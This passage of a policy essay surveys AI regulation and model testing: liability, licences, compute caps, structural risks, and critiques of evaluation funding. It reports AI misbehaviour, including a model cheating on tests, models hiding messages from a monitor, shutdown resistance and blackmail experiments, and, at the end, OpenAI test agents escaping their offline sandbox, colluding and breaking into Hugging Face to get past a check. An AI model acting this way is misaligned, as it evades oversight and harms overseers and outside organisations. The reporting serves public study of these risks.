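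The essay suggests changes that would give insurers a larger role. Ball had considered lifting the protection for incidents that caused more than $500 million in damage. The essay proposes making such a limit compulsory, setting it much lower and requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine test data sceptically. The public would be able to test each model, but the model wouldn't have to pass. If a developer ignored a failure, its insurer could raise the premium and a victim's lawyer could use the result as evidence.

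Under this plan, a test result affects how much a developer pays, not whether it may proceed. An uncertain result can still be useful because an insurer can raise the premium to cover the uncertainty, whereas a licensing office has to approve or refuse.

### Licences and compute caps

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal in *Declare and Justify* could supply the criteria for a licence to release a model. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their tests, and outside experts would review the reasons for those assumptions. For high-risk systems, development would stop unless the assumptions held "with very high probability".

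Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify the assumptions about a model acting on its own, so this standard, like the one Campos proposed in 2023, could amount to a moratorium if a regulator applied it strictly. Licences with easier conditions would provide less evidence that a model is safe. Under S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, a developer could deploy an advanced system only if it had complied with the bill's duties, and would otherwise face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials can check compliance more easily than they can check safety, but a developer that complies may still have a dangerous model.

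Inspectors can enforce a compute cap without testing the model, because they only count operations. But to set the first cap, lawmakers need some idea of how much computing makes a model dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the cap later if models reach a given score on tests of general ability with less computing than before. Suppose one model needed 10²⁵ operations to score 60 and a later one needed 2.5 × 10²⁴. The regulator would divide the cap by four, then lower it further as a safety margin, since such tests are imprecise.

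This is less demanding than testing for a danger threshold, because the test only has to compare two models fairly, not show what either could do to a power grid. If testers underrate both models equally, the errors cancel out, but they wouldn't if the newer model cheated much more, as Sol did. Counting its cheating as success would make the new training method look too efficient and push the cap too low. Counting it as failure could leave the cap too high.

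### Deciding when a system is superintelligent

A ban on superintelligence has to define what it bans. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill for a permanent ban. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". By the time they introduced the bill on 23 September, they were describing superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

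The change can affect whether a system is covered. A system might beat people at 45 of 100 kinds of task, equal them at 20 and do worse at 35. The first definition would cover it because it matches or exceeds people at 65, which is surely a broad range, but the second would not because it exceeds them at only 45, which is not most of them. A regulator would also have to choose the 100 tasks and decide whether to compare the system with an average person or the best specialist.

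Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, even if it is worse than people at most tasks. Nobody can test this directly, so testers would have to use substitutes, such as whether the AI can escape from a sealed computer or deceive a supervisor. The first summary also included any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. A developer would then have to show that no easy change would bring its system to that level. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5 to 71 percent, with no retraining, suggests that this would be hard.

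Tests are better suited to proving a violation than to proving compliance, because they establish only a lower bound on what a system can do. A system that beats people at most tasks in a fair trial has reached the forbidden level, but one that falls short may have reached it too. The ban covers development as well as release, so the regulator would ideally identify a prohibited system before anyone finished training it. That requires the forecasts that Barnett and Thiergart consider least reliable.

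The sponsors' plan includes testing. A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities for as long as they exist, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which implies that someone might build one before the agency recognised it. The bill's temporary pause on other advanced AI is easier to apply because it covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

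### How much each measure depends on tests

The grades below refer to tests of what models can do. Inspections of companies and chips don't count.

| Measure | Dependence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Some | Tests help to show what a developer should have foreseen, but so do past accidents and obvious lapses |
| Strict liability | Some | Logs may show what a model did alone; misuse cases may depend on how much it helped |
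| Punitive damages for near misses | Decisive | The award is proportional to the estimated chance of a disaster that has never happened |
| Compulsory insurance | Decisive | The insurer must set a price with no record of similar losses |
| Licence to train | Some | Officials can inspect the company, but how strict they should be depends on what the model may be able to do |
| Licence to release | Decisive | Officials must judge the finished model and its safeguards |
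| Compute cap | Some | Inspectors count operations, but regulators need tests to adjust the limit |
| Data-centre moratorium | None | It starts when the law does, whatever any model can do |
| Ban on superintelligence | Decisive | The law defines what it bans by ability |
| Merger ban | None | It depends on who owns which companies |

Defenders of testing can use these grades to argue that most structural measures depend on some testing. Without it, courts would have to guess at near-miss damages, and a licensing office would have no basis for approving a release. The grades don't show that a government must finish building the tests before it acts. It could pass a strict liability law or a compute cap now and improve the measurements later.

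Critics can reply that some structural measures still offer some protection when a test is wrong. Suppose testers wrongly conclude that a model can't help with a cyberattack. If the test is the only safeguard, the developer can release the model and has no further duties. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay for damage from an attack the model helped with, up to the value of its assets. Under a compute cap, the model would not have been built if it exceeded the limit, whatever the test found. Requiring a licence for release would not add this protection, because the licensing office would rely on the same mistaken result.

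Errors in adjusting a cap also tend to be limited, provided the original cap was roughly right. Suppose algorithms become five times as efficient but tests detect only a threefold gain. The regulator lowers a cap of 10²⁵ operations to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, when it should have chosen 2 × 10²⁴. Training runs between those two figures go ahead when they should not, but the cap still stops larger ones.

METR's judgement on Sol gives some support to both sides. METR's measurements were far too uncertain to enforce a 50-hour limit, but it could still use other evidence to conclude that Sol would not fully automate AI research. Rough measurement was enough for that conclusion, but even rough measurement requires people who test models, since the other evidence was benchmark scores and a trend that testers had spent years measuring.

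Barnett and Thiergart would use test results mainly to tighten restrictions, and would not treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they recommend that developers commit to stop at "conservative red lines", set well below the level that reliable tests would justify. A bad result would halt development until the developer made a stronger case for safety. They expect developers to face strong pressure to accept quick fixes, or to dismiss a bad result because the science is immature.

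This makes sense when tests can prove that a danger is present but not that it is absent, and it is compatible with a cap or a moratorium. As in the 2023 dispute, the difficulty is ending a stop, because someone would have to show that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that they had no adequate answer to how developers could do that.

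## Risks that testing a single model cannot show

Even tests that revealed everything a model can do would not show how many people would use it, which other AI systems it would interact with, or how companies and governments would change once they relied on it. Some researchers think much of the danger comes from these factors.

### Harm without misuse or malfunction

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually looked for a person who had misused a system or a system that had failed. They added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives so that even careful, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Before the First World War, for example, the interlocking timetables of European railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to start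 the war, although the trains worked as intended.

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. If it let one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and therefore escalate first in a crisis. A test of the tracking system would show how accurate it was but would not reveal this risk of escalation.

Competition can also make an ordinary accident more likely. In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed someone even though it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. Testing only the car's vision would not have revealed this problem, though testing the whole car as Uber ran it might have.

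Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had objected to licensing in 2023, made a related argument about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a request to click on a link. The harmful part is the linked web page, which the model has no access to. To refuse every request for a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. They therefore preferred defences outside the model, such as email scanners. They made exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

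They still wanted tests, to give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. The AI Security Institute's 32-step mock attack is close to what they asked for. Their argument is weaker when few models have a dangerous ability, because restricting those models gives defenders time to prepare. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, accepted many of their points but argued that some safety measures belong in the model.

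*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) explains why general-purpose models are harder to assess than older systems. A program that screens loan applications has one task, so an evaluator can count its mistakes. A general-purpose model may write children's stories or draft contracts, and these uses can cause different harms. The paper recommends regulating uses and every step that leads to a harm, rather than the model alone.

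### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Wages make up about 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to provide what people want, and people would have less money and bargaining power to demand it.

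Their example is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such a government can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing the money with them, and has less need to listen to everyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position. It could give some of the money to people who had lost their jobs, but they would be relying on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

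This argument rests on incentives and history, and it is hard to check early. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, but in a simplified scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only later. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### Agents that interact

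An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways groups of agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude.

In 2017, petrol stations in Germany began widely using programs that set prices partly in response to competitors. Profit margins rose by 9 percent in markets with competition and by 28 percent in markets with only two sellers. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. Testing one program alone would have shown only that it set prices well.

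Agents may also hide their cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model concealed a message in ordinary text for another to decode, while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 18 percent. Those models are old, and the researchers had told them to hide the message, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

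### Abilities added after training

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) defines a non-model gain as an improvement in ability that does not come from a model's main training run or the standard refinement after it. A test before release may therefore miss such a gain.

They describe three routes. The first, inference gain, comes from using more computing power to run the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and remove its safeguards, so an attacker who uses more tokens may not need to get past the protections on a stronger model.

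Systems gain is the added capability that comes from the tools and software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Once attackers know how to build such a system, the method can spread freely.

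Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified weapons data or knowledge of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as increasing training compute a thousandfold would. They acknowledge that secrecy makes the gain from restricted assets very hard to estimate.

Their evidence shows that such gains happen but not how large the gains usually are, and they ask researchers to measure this. One objection is that the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models would still control the danger. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level even if the best models stay ahead.

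Goemans and colleagues would keep model testing and add to it. Testers would ask what an attacker with a given budget could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. Developers would retest released models when someone found a better technique, and would try to forecast the gains from future techniques.

Other measures would apply beyond the model. A company whose product made a model much more capable would share responsibility for testing it. Agents could carry identification and have limited access. Cloud providers could look for suspicious customers, inspecting a customer's records only if, for example, a content filter flagged the customer and the customer's computing use suddenly rose. Goemans and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is yet legal or commercially practical on the scale required. They also want society to prepare for attacks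 that get through, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Nine of the 11 researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if other companies took on more responsibility. But the researchers still want developers to assess the risks from standard tools and longer reasoning.

### Regulating the company

A year earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, had proposed applying frontier AI law to companies rather than to particular models. Their main example of a compute threshold failing was OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding but had almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it.

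Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different figure, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a compute threshold. They could also cover a company because it has one large model, then regulate everything risky that the company does. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act similarly use training compute and revenue to decide which companies have the main duties.

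Regulating the company would cover dangers that no single model presents. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology, and a weaker model trained on secret research into pathogens. Each model might pass its own test, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. A company might also let a spy steal a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

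At a minimum, the company would have to disclose its riskiest activities. It might report at regular intervals on any new dangerous ability in the models it was training, storing or selling, and report major decisions in between. Regulators would not have to decide when an updated model became a new one. Stricter rules could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, independent auditors, or licences and constant inspections like those for nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse meaningful disclosure but take no position on the rest.

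They also warn that if a law took effect only when a model showed dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. This strengthens the case for structural measures, but regulators would still need tests to find out what a company had built.

A company might try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. If three of them spent $400 million each, none would reach $1 billion. Banking law already deals with this by treating businesses under common control as one, and the same rule would count the full $1.2 billion. Models well behind the frontier may eventually become dangerous too, and smaller companies or individuals may have them. This problem is harder, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to it.

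Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Wang and Barocas that a model is a poor target for regulation, but the two pairs disagree about what to regulate instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on how AI is used can apply too broadly. Under one Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

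### Which structural measures would help

Structural measures don't necessarily deal with structural risks. Strict liability and compute caps, for example, do little about harm that comes from many people's ordinary use of AI.

| Risk | Strict liability | Compute cap | More suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes a nuclear crisis more dangerous | None in practice | Depends on the computing that tracking needs | Agreements between governments |
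| Phishing and similar misuse | Weak, as victims can rarely trace the model | Weak, as small models can do it | Email filters and monitoring by whoever hosts the model |
| Gradual disempowerment | Almost none | Some delay | Taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and limits on AI ownership |
| Collusion between agents | Weak if no single agent caused the harm | Weak, as simple programs can collude | Competition law and market rules |
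| Abilities added after training | Useful if the harm is traceable | Weak, as it limits only the original training | Duties on the companies that add them |
| Poor security or supervision at a developer | Useful if the developer can pay | Little | Company-based regulation or a licence to train |

Suppose 1,000 companies each replace 50 workers with AI products, which together are built on 20 different models. The 50,000 people who lose their jobs can't sue a developer for their declining political influence, because no single model caused it and courts don't generally compensate people for losing work to a cheaper competitor. A compute cap wouldn't take the 20 models out of use either, though it might delay better models that could replace more people.

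*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that society would have to manage much of this risk through how it adopts AI and how it meets people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes and limits on AI's role, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more such rules reduce profits, the more reason companies have to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. An unconditional moratorium could provide more time, but it would face the same competition between countries.

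Collusion among AI agents is difficult to police. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes efforts to apply methods from human markets, such as audits and leniency for informers, but regulators would still have to work out which agent was responsible and tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

### How far tests have gone beyond the model

Defenders of testing can reply that evaluators don't have to test a model by itself. Evaluators have made the most progress in testing whole systems. The AI Security Institute and METR already test models that use tools and carry out long tasks. Such tests can find many of the gains that worry Goemans and colleagues, at least in systems that testers think to build.

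Testing groups of agents is at an earlier stage. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation. *Colosseum* (2026) has since proposed an audit for collusion, and *Institutional AI* studied collusion between language models in simulated markets. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) still treats collusion and cascading failures as risks that tests of single agents cannot predict. Testers also can't try every group. Ten different agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, not counting groups with several copies of the same agent.

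The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for monitoring after release, and the AI Security Institute has a programme that studies how people use AI. But in June 2026 Goemans and colleagues were still asking developers to explore continuous monitoring. Developers also cannot monitor how people use downloaded models.

To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring society instead of models. Governments could track AI's share of the economy, or the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. A bad result could lead to a tax or a limit on AI's role, much as a failed capability test can delay a release. But researchers don't yet know how far human influence could fall before people could no longer recover it, so governments have no basis for setting a threshold for action.

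## March 2026: the argument that testing crowds out regulation

In March 2026, Gabriel Alfour argued in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that testing AI models' capabilities does harm, should get no more money and perhaps should stop. Most other critics of these tests want better tests, or other rules to go with them. Alfour advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence and would gain if donors and testers followed his advice to switch to advocacy.

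### Alfour's four premises

Alfour's first premise is that a test for a dangerous ability is worth little unless the law stops developers from building or releasing models that have it. He draws on the testing organisation Apollo Research's account of how its work is meant to reduce risk. Apollo's first two assumptions are that regulations require independent audits and require action when a test finds something worrying.

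The second premise is that no such regulation exists. Alfour knew of no case in which outside testers had caused anyone to block, delay or restrict a model. The third premise is that testing takes attention and resources away from passing those laws. If all three are true, a working system would need both testing and regulation, and donors who fund testing are making regulation less likely.

The fourth premise is about the burden of proof. Alfour thinks AI companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone before they continue it, because the field is so unsettled. Leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but they still disagree about how likely this is and how to make AI safe. This premise doesn't depend on a shortage of money.

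His first premise is too strong. In a passage he quotes, Apollo says that testing is also meant to alarm people enough that they propose regulation. ControlAI itself uses experiments this way, citing Palisade's work on models that resist being shut down and Anthropic's on models that resort to blackmail, though Alfour says experts' warnings about extinction have been more useful. He objects mainly to the routine tests that companies invite before a release. One reader who broadly agreed with him thought the money for METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade or somewhere similar.

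### What his readers answered

Several readers said that the second premise was false, citing the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and laws in Texas and South Korea. One pointed out that the EU's code of practice calls for external evaluations. The EU comes closest to meeting Apollo's two assumptions, although its enforcement powers did not begin until August 2026. Alfour was wrong about Europe but largely right about the United States, since the California and New York laws don't ban the release of dangerous models.

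Other readers argued that lawmakers adopt what already works. SB 53, for example, turned the companies' voluntary frameworks into a legal duty. Alfour quotes METR describing its work on scaling policies as a first step for the labs themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers". Policymakers still used the idea, but left out the promise to stop.

One reader also claimed that evaluators had often been "quite instrumental" in getting such laws passed, but gave no example. METR reports giving technical assistance to the European AI Office, but this helps officials apply a law that has already passed. To show that evaluators helped get a law passed, researchers would need to compare successive drafts of the bill with evaluators' submissions and ask committee staff which changes came from the evaluators.

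The charge of crowding out depends on the third premise, for which Alfour gives no figures. One reader, though uneasy about testers' closeness to the companies, said Alfour had not explained how it made regulation less likely. Another suggested a mechanism. Testing attracts people because it seems cooperative, whereas campaigning for a law creates conflict. If a tester then tells an official that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe, the official may become too complacent, even if the statement is true.

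Alfour's own explanation is that testers depend on the companies, which decide who gets access to a model, when they get it and what they must keep confidential. He quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said that METR had worked under agreements that gave it no formal permission to warn anyone. He also says insiders told him they would lose access if they criticised a company in public. Nobody can check these anonymous accounts, but one of his sharpest critics thought this a much better argument than his complaints about who had worked or lived with whom.

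### Rules first, then tests

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, had made a similar argument in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023). Its subject was audits for harms such as discrimination and manipulation, not extinction. It argued that audits were displacing firm limits on what companies could do. Companies, it said, could absorb an audit as a business expense, while the work of finding harm was left to the researchers and communities with the least money.

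AI Now thought more highly of audits in which a regulator checks a company against a standard already set in law, as Australia's competition authority did with the travel website Trivago. It also said that audits by journalists and independent researchers, who had no contract with the company, had inspired campaigns against AI harms. In September 2026 its co-executive director, Amba Kak, was still asking for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", according to the institute's record of its press coverage.

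Abdu and Jacobs similarly argue in their 2026 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that AI evaluations have come before agreed standards. In other industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and evaluators then check whether a product meets it. Because there are many competing AI tests and no agreement on which ones count, a company can choose those that suit it.

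Abdu and Jacobs cite Dario Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee as an example of how a focus on testing can delay regulation. The Anthropic chief executive compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and asked for money to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for research instead of rules. It can also be read more charitably, since Amodei said he wanted the research so that a testing and auditing regime would work. Abdu and Jacobs don't want to abandon testing. They write that "governance by evaluation is not the problem" and ask policymakers to settle standards first, with the public taking part.

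### When a demand for evidence becomes a delay

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examine a broader form of the problem in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research. They print three unlabelled passages and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action and one from the letter that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote against SB 1047. The passages sound alike, but this doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong or insincere, because people ask for more research both when they lack evidence and when they want to delay.

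They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. A note was later added to the article stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were.

Casper and his co-authors propose a remedy that distinguishes process rules, which govern how developers work, from substantive rules, which limit what they may do. A process rule might make developers register a model or assess its risks. The paper accepts that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. Casper and his co-authors think it is a reason to pass process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 such measures begins with government institutes that evaluate AI systems and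 includes independent risk assessments.

Alfour can use their history of delay, but their programme starts with the work he wants to stop, and their concession covers compute caps and bans. Their survey of seven jurisdictions also fits poorly with the claim that testing crowds out regulation. In February 2025 Britain had a testing institute and none of the other 14 measures, while the EU had a comparable body and eight of the others in full. Whatever held Britain back, having a testing body did not stop the EU from adopting other measures.

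Casper and his co-authors expect evidence to persuade people. Leicht, who supports testing, doubts it will do so reliably. If a model schemes against its user in an experiment, people who already worried about scheming see proof of danger, while sceptics reply that the testers set the model up to do it. A legislature that wanted to ban models above some level of scheming would have trouble agreeing on the level.

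Leicht worries more that people will get used to doing nothing about alarming test results. Companies have published such results alongside new models and released the models as planned. He argues that if the results showed serious danger, the release was a scandal and the testers should have said so, but if they showed only a trend to watch, the alarm was premature and sceptics can cite it next time. His example is OpenAI's o1, whose uneventful release could later be used as an argument for ignoring testers. He wants each evaluation to end with a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits, though someone other than the tester could make it.

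Alfour's fourth premise reflects a fear that companies will treat a clean result as permission to proceed, whereas Leicht describes companies that proceed after a bad one. Researchers could examine both problems by listing every frontier release since 2023, with the test results available beforehand, any delay or new safeguard that followed, and the reasons the company gave. Nobody appears to have assembled such a record. If Alfour is right, it should show that companies release models faster and with fewer safeguards after a clean test than after no test at all. If Leicht is right, bad results should make less difference each year.

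### Where the money went

Evaluators have received large grants. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint testing project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a charity profile, puts METR's operating budget at around $8.2 million in 2025, while GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* gives annual revenue of $14 million. Revenue can exceed spending, so both figures may be right.

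Funding for measuring AI kept growing after Alfour's essay. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists an $8.5 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and another of $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI mostly tracks general AI progress and does less testing for particular dangers, so it is only a partial example of what Alfour criticises.

Advocates for a ban have worked with far fewer resources. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three full-time policy advisers in Britain persuaded 125 members of Parliament from several parties to sign a statement in the sixteen months after December 2024. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti asked for far more in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The Center for AI Policy, which had written a model licensing bill, once warned supporters that it would close within 30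 days because its traditional donors would not keep funding it.

These figures show that donors gave generously to evaluators and that some advocates were short of money, but not that one caused the other. The Audacious Project, which raised the $38 million, supports work on urgent problems of every kind, so without METR's proposal the money might have gone to health or climate projects. ControlAI also grew while testing budgets rose. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), and had expanded its work in Canada and Germany. It might have grown faster if fewer donors had been paying for tests, but nobody has measured this.

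Donors' records could settle much of the question of whether funding for testing displaces funding for advocacy. Researchers would sort every AI grant from 2022 to 2026 by purpose, then compare donors who began to fund testing with similar donors who did not. If there is displacement, the grants that new funders of testing make to advocates should fall, or grow more slowly, after their first large grant to a tester. Researchers could also interview donors to find out what each would otherwise have supported.

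### Where the staff went

Alfour lists people who moved between AI companies and evaluators. METR's chief executive had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and senior staff at the British institute came from the same two companies. Two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire, a start-up that studies how AI models work internally and, in Alfour's view, uses what it learns to make them more capable.

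Readers replied that the field is small and that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street because they need people who understand banks. Alfour answered that shared careers and friendships make shared opinions more likely even if nobody acts improperly. He is probably right, but his list concerns independence, and nobody on it left an advocacy group. The list would support the third premise only if those people would otherwise have campaigned for laws, which seems doubtful for most engineers from OpenAI or DeepMind.

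Researchers would learn more from what happened to the applicants whom evaluators rejected. If many narrowly rejected applicants went on to campaign for stricter laws, and few of the successful ones ever did, testing jobs were probably taking staff from advocacy. If the rejected applicants mostly joined AI companies, testing was competing with those companies for staff instead.

### What supporters of testing asked lawmakers for

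Alfour says that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to fight regulation alongside AI companies, but he doesn't name a bill that an evaluator opposed. Nobody appears to have published a count of what evaluators have told legislatures, so the evidence is a few stated positions, mostly from people and organisations that support testing.

Some of them backed structural measures too. Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter and co-authored the 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks. Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, with its release ban and liability for harm, while he was involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI evaluations. Leicht writes that Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but that it arguably reduced support for the bill. He also notes that the same donors often fund both evaluators and groups that lobby for compulsory tests, which opponents can easily criticize.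 Testing can therefore hurt a strong bill even when it takes no money away from the bill's supporters.

Amodei has gone to Capitol Hill to back a ban on sending powerful Nvidia chips to China, according to 24/7 Space News. Such a ban applies regardless of test results, but it would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In California, Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047 that would have restricted its own conduct before any harm occurred.

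Business groups have used testing as the political version of the claim predicts. The AI Now Institute quotes Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce telling a House hearing in 2022 that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and that the Chamber supported voluntary federal guidelines. The Chamber made nearly the same argument against SB 1047 two years later, after the government had set up a testing institute. The Chamber's opposition to binding rules before the testing institute existed counts against the idea that the institute changed the Chamber's position. The institute may still have made the argument more convincing to undecided lawmakers.

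METR, which evaluates AI models, told donors in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company looked "much more promising" for judging risks from misalignment than assessments of a single model at release. This approach is closer to the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed than to the system Alfour attacks, but METR was describing a method and did not ask for a law.

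Political spending may also explain the missing laws. The two biggest AI political action committees had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates by the end of June 2026, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). METR's $17 million grant was less than a tenth of the amount raised. An offshoot of Leading the Future, a pro-industry committee, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. Public First Action, which favours safety measures, has less money than Leading the Future. Even if donors had given advocates of regulation everything they gave METR, those advocates would still have faced much richer opponents.

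Defenders of testing can point to the framework limiting exports of advanced chips and model weights that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. Within four months, a new administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. *The LLM Mirage* argues that it was easy to bargain away because it counted computing power and never defined the harm it was meant to prevent, so officials could drop it without showing that the danger had passed. But President Trump had also revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report their safety tests, so its link to testing did not protect that order from the change of government.

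An experiment with legislators' staff could test the political version of the argument more directly. Researchers would describe a strict liability bill to all of them and tell half, chosen at random, that a government institute already tests the models. If testing crowds out regulation, that half should support the bill less. With 200 people in each half, chance could produce a difference of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment would detect only a large effect. A third group could read that the institute had found a serious danger. If this group supported the bill more than the group that wasn't told about the institute, a tester that published alarming results would help the bill overall.

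## July to December 2026: escaped agents and company pauses

In July 2026, four months after Alfour published his essay, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when the AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped or withheld some of their work.

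### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and use a software flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI tested it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline.

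The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, then used the server to reach the internet and look for answers. Between 10 and 12 July they took control of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Over the following week they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

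Most of the agents already had the correct answers. They had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, and they were trying to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack. It also reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake, which made the record of what the agents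 did partly unreliable.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. One first reached the internet on 26 May, and around then one of the company's teams noticed the messages and the internet access. The people who handled a server failure on 5 July did not know what these signs meant. They fixed the server, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had built a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later.

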